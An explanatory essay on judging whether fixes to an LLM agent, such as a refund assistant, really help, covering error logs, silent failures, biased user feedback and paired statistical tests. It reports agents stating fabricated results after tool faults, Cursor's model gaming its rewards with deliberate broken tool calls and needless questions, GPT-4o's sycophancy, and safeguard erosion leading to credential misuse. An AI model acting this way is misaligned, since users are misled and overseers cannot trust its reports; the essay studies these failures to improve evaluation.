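A count of failed tool calls combines failures with different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the agent may have supplied a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned a garbled response that the agent did not check. If a payment service has an outage in the week after a fix to the agent, the count rises for a reason unrelated to the fix.

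A payment may have gone through even when the log records a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes actions that the server completes even though its reply does not reach the agent in time. The refund assistant could then log a failure, try again and pay the customer twice.

An agent can also run into errors and still finish the job. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trying to order an iPad through a company's software. One wrote badly formatted requests and tried addresses that did not exist, but worked around both problems and placed the order. Another had no tool for placing orders, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The agent that placed the order could easily look worse if judged only by its error count.

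### Wrong answers that raise no error

When the refund assistant counts from the order date and refuses a customer, nothing crashes, every tool call succeeds, and none of the events in the table occurs. Air Canada had a similar problem with a chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal held the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) includes this case among 36 public incidents and classes 53% of them as silent. The percentage is a poor guide to agents in general because the collection contains only public cases and includes failures of older software, such as the British Post Office's accounting system.

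A controlled experiment gives better evidence of when agents fail silently. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools while four agents worked on 30 tasks with known answers. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | No result claimed |
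|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returned only part of the data, without an error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. An error log would record that query as successful. It would also record an error for each denied permission, although in most runs with a denial the agent claimed no result that could mislead anyone.

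Repeated attempts were a useful warning that a task was going badly. When the fault was permanent, agents that retried the same failing call three or more times answered correctly in 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for those that retried it at most once. Some of this difference comes from the type of fault, because agents retried more when a tool denied access, and those tasks were hard to complete anyway. The warning also missed most of the dangerous cases, since about 93% of the wrong answers stated as fact came from runs with no more than one retry.

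Logs can help with some of these cases if they include what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that used code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool results, and to recompute simple totals. A stronger language model also supervised the agent's steps. Together they reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. But the $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received, so the arithmetic check alone would probably have passed it. The order date would also pass, because it appears in the order record.

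Kaynar and colleagues caused the faults themselves, so their percentages don't measure how often tools fail in use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a deployed personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks reported no problem during most of the incidents. In one, error messages from a failed request got into the material for a daily summary. The language model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as routine news.

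A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so this doesn't mean that logs miss 70% of all failures. The study also covers only one system, and Wu, who runs it, classified the incidents with an AI collaborator and no independent check. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), examined whether an automated reader could do this person's job. It found that such a reader could clearly detect only 3 of the 24 incidents recorded by then, and partly detect 5 more.

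### What the errors are divided by

An error rate can fall because the system makes fewer errors on the same work or because it attempts different work. Suppose the shop's log records every failure, and the assistant makes 80 errors in 1,000 requests, a rate of 8%. After a fix, it hands 300 hard requests to staff and makes 28 errors in the remaining 700, a rate of 4%.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
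|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests handed to staff | 0 | 300 |
| Errors | 80 | 28 |
| Errors per request attempted | 8% | 4% |
| Correct completions | 920 | 672 |

The error rate halves, from 8% to 4%, but the assistant completes 248 fewer requests correctly and may not have improved at all. If 52 of the original 80 errors were on hard requests, the old version made 28 errors on the 700 easier ones, the same number as the new version. A significance test would not detect this, because the fall from 80 errors in 1,000 requests to 28 in 700 is too large to attribute to chance.

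Handing the hard requests to staff may still be a good decision. On these figures, staff handle 300 requests to prevent 52 errors, or nearly six requests per error. If staff make no mistakes, handing these requests over saves money when a wrong decision costs the shop more than about six staff reviews. The manager needs the number of handovers and completions to work this out.

The choice of unit can also mislead. If 1,000 requests take three tool calls each and 80 calls fail, the failure rate is 2.7% of calls. Adding three unnecessary but successful lookups to every request would halve the rate to 1.3%, even though 80 calls would still fail. Google's *Embracing Risk* measures reliability as the share of all requests that succeed, so extra calls within a request don't inflate the result.

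The number of requests should also come from outside the assistant. Wu describes a daily job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. It produced no errors and left no log to search. If the shop's website counts the requests customers submit, a request the assistant never started will show up as missing.

Anthropic suggests tracking error rates on a fixed set of tasks, so that the number and mix of tasks stay the same for every version. Live requests are still needed to find problems the fixed set doesn't contain.

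### How a fix can lower the count but not the failures

A fix can also remove errors from the log without preventing them, even if nobody intends it. A system that rewrites its own code and keeps whichever version logs the fewest errors will tend to keep changes that hide errors.

The simplest way to lose errors from a log is to discard exceptions, the signals a program raises when a step fails. Code can catch an exception and carry on without recording it, much as the program in Wahi's prototype turned unreadable ratings into 3s and improved the score. Wu found an audit program that counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it reported that every rule held. In the same system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. The shop can guard against this by requiring each request to end in a recorded success, failure or handover, and confirming that the three totals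 add up to the number of requests received. It can also deliberately break something, as Wu does, such as the payment tool in a test copy, to confirm that the error count rises.

Silent retries are harder to judge because they often help customers. If one call in five fails at random and the assistant tries up to three times, only 0.8% of requests fail. But the tool is as unreliable as before, and each retry adds delay. Retrying a payment also risks paying twice. When the cause is permanent, such as a missing file, retries only waste time and money, as *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes. The shop should log every attempt under its request number and report how many requests succeeded on the first try. It can also give each refund an identifier so that the payment service rejects duplicates.

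A fix may change what the log records, for example by relabeling errors as warnings or raising a time limit from 10 seconds to 60 so that slow calls no longer count. Detail can also disappear by accident. When a provider's free usage ran out in Wu's system, three layers of software each removed part of the explanation, until the alert contained only a generic "Bad Gateway" message. The shop should count errors from the logs kept by the payment service, the database and the web server, which the assistant can't edit. It should run the same counting program, unchanged, on the records of both versions. Alerts need similar independence. Three separate alarms in Wu's system failed during one nine-hour outage, which led to a rule that an alert must not depend on the system it reports on.

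Better logging can raise the error count even when nothing has got worse. If a fix starts recording exceptions that the old version discarded, an acceptance rule based on the raw count would reject the fix.

Finally, the assistant can avoid errors by attempting less. If it refused every customer without looking up the order, it would make no tool calls, so none could fail. Google makes the related point that software engineers protect too heavily against unexpected events may be very stable but unappealing to users. The countermeasure is to report correct completions alongside errors, using end-state checks where the shop has them.

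### Rare errors and gradual releases

Even an honest count says little about rare errors unless there are many runs. Suppose the new version completes 300 test runs without a crash. If its true crash rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

So the shop can't rule out a crash rate just under 1%, or almost ten crashes a day at 1,000 requests a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Repeating the same ten requests 30 times each would be less informative than running 300 different requests, because if only certain requests trigger an error, the ten may not include one of them.

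Showing that one low rate is lower than another takes more runs still. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of declaring a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 4% to 3%,

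n = 7.84 · (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300.

Detecting a fall in the error rate from 8% to 4% takes only about 550 runs per version. But a team that writes 20 versions of its instructions every night would need over 100,000 runs a night to detect a one-point improvement in each.

Live traffic can supply some of these runs. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends sending a small share of requests to a new version while the old one handles the rest, then comparing their error rates over the same period. Comparing last week with this week is riskier, since customers' requests and outside services may have changed too. The log must also separate the two versions. If the new one handles 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those, its failures amount to 1% of all requests, which a manager could overlook.

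At 1,000 requests a day, a 5% share gives the new version 50 requests. By the same reasoning as above, that is enough to detect a jump in the error rate from 4% to 20% in about a day, but detecting a fall from 4% to 3% would take about seven weeks. Splitting the traffic equally would shorten this to about 11 days but expose half the customers to an untested version. Google therefore suggests several stages, starting with a small one to check for clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and including more traffic in later ones.

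Google's engineers also use error rates to decide when to stop making changes. They set a target for the share of requests that must succeed, and the share allowed to fail is the error budget. With a target of 99.99%, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail on 250 of them. A monitoring system counts the failures, so the measurement doesn't depend on the judgment of the developers or the engineers responsible for reliability. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once none is left, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises freezing all changes except urgent security and bug fixes.

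The refund shop could apply the same rule to an assistant that rewrites its own instructions. With 30,000 requests a month and a target of 98%, the assistant would have to stop rewriting them after 600 logged errors. But it could wrongly refuse 3,000 customers without adding to that count, because the log would record each refusal as a completed request.

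## What user feedback can and cannot measure

When the assistant wrongly refuses a request, the error log records the request as completed, but the customer may complain, leave a one-star rating or write back with the delivery date. These reactions don't come from the model, so they can expose a mistake that the assistant and its judge share. But they reflect what the customer noticed and cared about, which may not be whether the assistant applied the policy correctly.

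### Stated feedback and behaviour

Stated feedback is users' opinion of the work, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a complaint. Behavioural feedback is what they do afterwards, such as when a programmer keeps or deletes an agent's edit, or a customer asks again, abandons the conversation or reopens the case a week later. Software can count all of these by a fixed rule, but each item reflects a person's judgement. The count is therefore independent of the model, but it is not ground truth, because people can be mistaken, indifferent or pleased for bad reasons.

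The assistant can also influence that judgement. A customer who has never read the policy may believe a polite explanation that the 30 days run from the order date and rate the refusal as fair. Only customers who know the policy or look it up are likely to object.

People often respond to a poor answer by rephrasing the request or pointing out the mistake, and this kind of feedback has to be interpreted before it can be counted. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled such messages by hand in just over 100 conversations, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find them. It found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but the measure would still depend on a model's judgment of which messages express dissatisfaction.

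### Problems that evaluations missed

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms the decline and traces it to three faults in the company's systems. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could discard the most likely next word. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

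The users were right, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation. The first fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. If, hypothetically, 1% of users complain about a normal answer and 10% about a degraded one, a fault of that size would raise the complaint rate from 1% to only 1.07%. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, which would raise the rate to about 2.4%. The complaints also didn't point to one cause, because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms.

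A case from spring 2026 is closer to the refund assistant, because it involved a change to written instructions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic ran broader tests while investigating users' complaints about the agent, and one showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after release.

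Both accounts describe complaints that led to the discovery of real faults. Neither includes a count of the complaints that uncovered no fault, so they can't show how often a rise in complaints means that something has broken.

Feedback can also contain information that a model judge fails to use. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests and had models revise them, with or without a comment from a simulated user. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. For the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

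The model that planted the errors also wrote the simulated comments, so it knew more about the errors than most real users would. In real conversations, the judge preferred the revision that resolved the user's complaint in only 34% of Gemini Flash's cases. But a model also decided which complaints counted as resolved, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The experiment with planted errors, where the kappa was 0.81, is much firmer evidence.

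The judge may only need to see the feedback. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare answers written with the user's feedback to answers written from scratch. It preferred the answers written with feedback 19% of the time when it could not see the feedback and 48% of the time when it could. The refund judge would likewise have a better chance of noticing its mistake if it read a complaint that quoted the policy.

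### When different users respond

Suppose the shop invites all customers to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of every 1,000 customers, 600 are satisfied and 400 are not. Under the old instructions, 5% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones respond. As a fix, the shop then instructs the assistant to ask for a rating whenever a refund goes through. This raises the response rate among satisfied customers to 15% and changes nothing else.

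| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 30 | 90 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 400 | 400 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 27% | 53% |

The approval rate nearly doubles although nobody is more satisfied. The manager could notice that the response rate has risen from 11% to 17%, or that 80 of every 1,000 customers still give a thumbs-down. As with error rates, the thumbs-down count should be divided by a number the fix can't change, in this case the number of customers. This measure would still mislead if the fix made dissatisfied customers leave before the survey appeared, since thumbs-down would then fall with no improvement in the service.

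In general, let u be the share of customers who are satisfied, a the response rate among them, and b the response rate among the others. If every rating is sincere, then

thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down = u/(1 − u) × a/b.

The shop observes only the left side. A higher ratio may mean more satisfied customers or a greater willingness among them to respond.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where ratings implied a quality of 34% but the estimated true figure was 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones to produce that gap. The example comes from an earlier filing by the same researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm that gaps this large are common.

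Morandi and Viswanathan also simulated the problem on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and a biased selection of them as simulated feedback. The raw average of this feedback was 25 to 43 points off. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only with rough prior knowledge of how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without it, similar corrections were still 22 to 33 points off. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can infer this from the feedback itself. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up also depends on how many users are dissatisfied, which is what the operator is trying to find out. Contacting a random sample of users, and following up with those who don't reply, would give the operator better information.

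### Users reward agreement

Even with a high response rate, users sometimes approve of the wrong things. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

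OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) links thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to sycophancy in a model update. The update added this data as a reward signal in training, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

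User approval also helped the update pass its final review. OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had used similar human reactions both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so the final check was poorly suited to catch a bias introduced in training. This resembles circular evaluation, although people made the judgements, and it is also a case of Goodhart's law.

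Feedback after the full release, together with other monitoring, helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Users can reward harmful behaviour with praise. Liu and colleagues found in chat logs that positive feedback was rare and that the requests preceding it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused, to encourage it to continue. The refund shop has a milder version of this problem. A customer who returns a lamp after three months and is wrongly given $60 back will probably give five stars, while a customer who is correctly refused may give one star.

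### Users cannot see every defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and failed the provided checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed those checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

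They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so a manager could hardly have used the ratings to tell good code from bad.

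Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but their tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced revealing evidence but failed to see what it meant.

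The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of this difference may be the time the repair itself took. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, mainly when compared with their own usual ratings.

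The 39% success rate is specific to these defects, which the researchers planted in short, low-stakes exercises. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The weak link between confidence and correctness is more relevant to user ratings, because the people who give ratings have usually done less checking than these participants.

### Feeling faster and being faster

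Users may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

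The developers reported their own times, so the 19% figure includes some human error. But recording how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. The 95% interval is also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. Even the lower end is a slowdown, while the developers' impression was that AI had saved them 20%.

That trial's result no longer applies to current tools. A February 2026 follow-up covered 57 developers using newer tools on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

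METR calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change because some developers and tasks were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they would not want to do without it. The experiment probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem. Selection can distort a randomised trial, as it can a satisfaction survey, if participants decide which cases to include.

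The follow-up changes the estimate of how useful AI is, but it doesn't retest the gap between perceived and actual time savings. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the same workers gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they were better calibrated or because they overcorrected.

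### Training on live user responses

Users' behaviour seems harder to fake than their praise, and the software company Cursor uses it to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company releases a version of the model, collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and trains the next version. A full cycle takes about five hours, including tests before release. In comparisons on live users, the method increased how often the model's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These are Cursor's own figures, without error margins, and the company doesn't explain how it identifies dissatisfaction.

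The model learned two ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model could avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it would probably fail. Such calls became more common during training until Cursor began counting them as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Some questions were useful, but the reward favoured asking them even when they were not, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

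Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model serves real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done. They write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows how important that condition is. Composer's exploits were visible as broken calls and missing edits, but an exploit that pleased users would look like success.

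User feedback can also arrive before a problem is visible. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, too early to reflect a defect that appears a month later. The company expects slower but clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks. In a refund shop, a customer may not dispute a refusal until the card statement arrives. The manager therefore needs to allow the same waiting period for the old and new versions before comparing them. If the new version's first week is compared with cases the old version handled a month ago, the new version will have fewer reopened cases partly because customers have had less time to reopen them.

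### Measures that are hard to satisfy without helping

The evidence favours some measures over others, although no study here compares them all directly.

| Measure | How it can improve without helping the user |
|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up | The assistant flatters users, or different users respond |
| Fewer dissatisfied messages or repeated requests | Users give up, or believe a wrong explanation |
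| Shorter conversations | Users abandon the task sooner |
| Fewer reopened cases | Reopening becomes harder, or customers complain to their bank instead |
| Share of edits kept | The model attempts only safe edits, or users miss defects |
| Requests that led to work still in use after a month | Defects stay hidden for longer than a month |

Poor work is probably least likely to score well on the last measure. A result counts as a success only if users still rely on it after they have had time to find its faults. The measure also includes every request, so a model can't raise its score by asking needless questions or declining hard tasks. Measures based on the absence of a reaction are weaker, because a user who doesn't respond may be satisfied or may have given up.

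Refunds have no close equivalent of code that stays in use. The shop could count customers who contact it again about the same order, through any channel, or dispute the charge with their bank within 60 days. This would catch some wrong refusals, but not those customers accept without protest. An assistant that refunded everyone would do very well on this measure, so the manager would still have to compare the refunds with the policy.

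## How to test a fix without relying on the system's own verdict

Suppose an employee suspects that the refund assistant counts the 30 days from the wrong date, and changes its instructions to "30 days from delivery". The shop can test this fix in eight steps, none of which needs the assistant's opinion of its own work:

1. Write down the expected effect and the acceptance rule.
2. Freeze the test tasks, the correct answers and the scoring code.
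3. Run the old version twice to see how much its results vary.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks.
5. Run the chosen version on held-out tasks, which neither the assistant nor the employee has seen.
6. Release it to a random share of customers.
7. Watch completed requests, errors and feedback together.
8. Restore the old version if any of them crosses a limit from step 1.

### Before the new version runs

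The employee should predict which tasks the fix will affect and how much the score will rise. Here the gains should come from requests about parcels that took several days to arrive. If the score rises mainly on unrelated requests, the fix didn't work as the employee expected, and the rise may be noise. The manager should also choose the acceptance rule before the test, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a rule that the fix passes.

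Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough while changes still have large effects, but a more mature agent needs more tasks. Two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on each task, and the set should include requests that call for opposite decisions. Testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic also keeps a set of tasks that the agent already handles, where the pass rate should stay near 100%.

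If staff find a wrong label after the freeze, they should correct it and rescore both versions. The freeze should also cover safety rules in the assistant's instructions. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents whose instructions contained several overlapping safeguards. Deleting one safeguard caused almost no visible harm while another still worked, so the tests gave no reason to keep it. After one series of accepted deletions, the agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with its original model but 57.5% with a weaker one. A larger test set can make this worse, because it reliably detects the small gain in task success from removing a safeguard that hinders the task.

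### Two runs of the unchanged assistant

Suppose the shop runs the old version twice on 200 test requests, and 24 of them get a different result the second time. If each of the 24 is equally likely to go from pass to fail or from fail to pass, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

√24 / 200 ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

A rise of two or three points after a fix is therefore weak evidence, since the unchanged assistant often varies by that much.

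The two runs measure the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise. They can't measure data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Another 200 requests might include more late parcels and give a different score even if the assistant answered consistently.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces data noise, and averaging several attempts at each task reduces prediction noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When error margins are calculated separately for two typical models, their scores must differ by about 11 points for p to fall below 0.05. Pairing their results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. As with rare errors, though, repeated attempts can't replace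 a variety of tasks.

### A paired comparison of 200 tasks

The shop now runs each version once on the 200 requests and compares the ledger with the correct amounts.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 120 | 10 |
| **Old version fails** | 22 | 48 |

Success rises from 130 tasks to 142, or from 65% to 71%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could easily produce this result. It ignores the 168 tasks with the same result both times, since they favour neither version. If the fix made no difference, each of the other 32 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 22 heads in 32 tosses is about 2.5%, and the two-sided test doubles this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction:

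p = 2 × [C(32, 22) + C(32, 23) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.0501.

The p-value for the fix is just above the 0.05 threshold. It would have been 0.02 if one of the ten losses had been a gain, and 0.11 if one of the gains had been a loss. An approximate 95% interval for the improvement runs from zero to 12 points, so the fix probably helps, but perhaps only slightly.

The same six-point rise would be much stronger evidence if it came from 12 gains and no losses (p = 0.0005), and much weaker if it came from 52 gains and 40 losses (p of about 0.25). The losses also matter in themselves. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule that can count each loss more heavily than a gain and limits the share of previously solved tasks that a fix may break. If the shop counts a loss as twice as bad as a gain is good, the 22 gains barely outweigh the 10 losses, and the results no longer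 give evidence of a net benefit (p is about 0.48).

Staff should read the ten lost cases. Perhaps several involve parcels that never arrived, so the assistant has no delivery date to count from and now refuses. The employee can add a rule for such parcels, but that is a new fix and needs its own test.

For an effect of this size, 200 tasks give only about an even chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would take roughly 350 tasks if both versions ran on the same ones, or about 940 per version if each ran on different ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar saving from pairing across 40 pairs of models, where paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items.

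The shop must not keep adding tasks until p falls below 0.05, because repeated checks give a useless fix more chances to pass. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) adapts a test that allows checking after every task. It works like a series of bets that starts with one unit of money. Each gain multiplies the money by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the fix passes if the total ever reaches 20. If the fix is useless, the bets are fair or worse, so the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Eight gains in a row at the start would be enough to pass (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). After 22 gains and 10 losses the total is 7.3, so the fix would pass only if the gains had come early enough for the total to reach 20 along the way.

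### The best of many fixes

A search for the highest score inflates it even when the scoring is perfect, because some fixes are lucky in the tasks they meet. Suppose the shop tests ten useless fixes, and each measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero:

1.54 × 5 ≈ 7.7 points.

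If all 20 versions tested in a night were useless, the best would still appear to gain 9.3 points. Wang, Xia and colleagues call this effect by its established name, the Optimizer's Curse. An ordinary significance test doesn't remove it, because with ten useless fixes there is about a 22% chance that at least one shows a significant gain.

The shop should therefore pick the winner on one set of tasks and measure its gain on held-out tasks. A winner that doesn't actually help has an expected gain of zero there, since its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. But if the shop tests ten winners on the held-out tasks and keeps the best, luck can again inflate the measured gain. Held-out tasks become less reliable with repeated use, so staff need to replace them.

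### Keeping any fix that does not lower the score

Wahi keeps a patch if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before. This rule keeps most useless fixes. If the results of 32 tasks change at random, gains equal or outnumber losses 57% of the time. If only four change, as might happen in a suite of fewer than 20 cases, the figure is 69%. The rule also keeps some harmful fixes. If each of the 32 changed results has a 60% chance of being a loss, the fix lowers the pass rate by about three points on average, but the rule still keeps it about one time in six.

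Requiring a strictly higher score helps, but not enough. In So and colleagues' experiments, that rule still accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. Such an edit is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so about 28% of these comparisons must have been ties. Wahi's rule, which accepts ties, would have accepted around 64%.

These acceptances add up when the process repeats. ZayxShawn had small models rewrite their own prompts in a setting where no substantial improvement was available. When the models kept every change that scored higher, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found no improvement in 72% to 100% of those changes. The weakest model lost about five points of accuracy. With the betting test, the models accepted less than one change per run. These results come from three runs per model, all with old models from one family.

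A strict test also rejects real improvements. When So and colleagues made an edit with a true gain of 7.5 points, a paired test on 40 tasks accepted it in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the rule that keeps any higher score. A gain of 7.5 points on 40 tasks is three tasks, and the one-sided test they used needs at least five gains, even when there are no losses.

Stricter acceptance rules have a less clear effect on final performance than on false acceptances. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared acceptance rules over 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models. Of the updates accepted for a higher score, 45.6% brought no improvement on separate test tasks, compared with 2.8% under the paper's own rule. The average final gains were close, at 23.6 points for keeping any higher score and 24.8 for the paper's rule.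 ZayxShawn's test finished slightly lower, at 22.4, and an even stricter test accepted nothing. A careless rule can still make progress when good fixes are plentiful, but performance also drops along the way, and a shop's customers would be affected. The worst drop averaged five points.

The purpose of Wahi's rule is sensible, because some fixes make instructions shorter or clearer without raising the score. For these fixes, the shop can decide in advance how large a loss to tolerate, say two points, and require evidence that any real loss is smaller. In the 200-task example, the interval from zero to 12 points would meet that condition. Gao, Qi and Cui also build a tolerance into their rule, but theirs is ten points, which would be far too large for refunds.

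### Wahi's safeguards and their record

Besides dividing the work among separate components, Wahi has a program check each patch before the judge sees it, and the judge can't overrule a rejection. The program rejects a patch if it contains more than one new example or more than two edits to the instructions (five for an approved restructuring). It also rejects patches that tell the agent to read files or run commands, or that break the required output format.

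Wahi splits larger suites once into training and held-out cases. The components that write and grade patches never see the held-out cases, and the program that runs them reports only the overall pass rate. On his largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain is a net improvement of two cases. Even if two cases improved and none got worse, p would be 0.5. Seven of his ten suites have fewer than 20 cases and therefore no held-out set.

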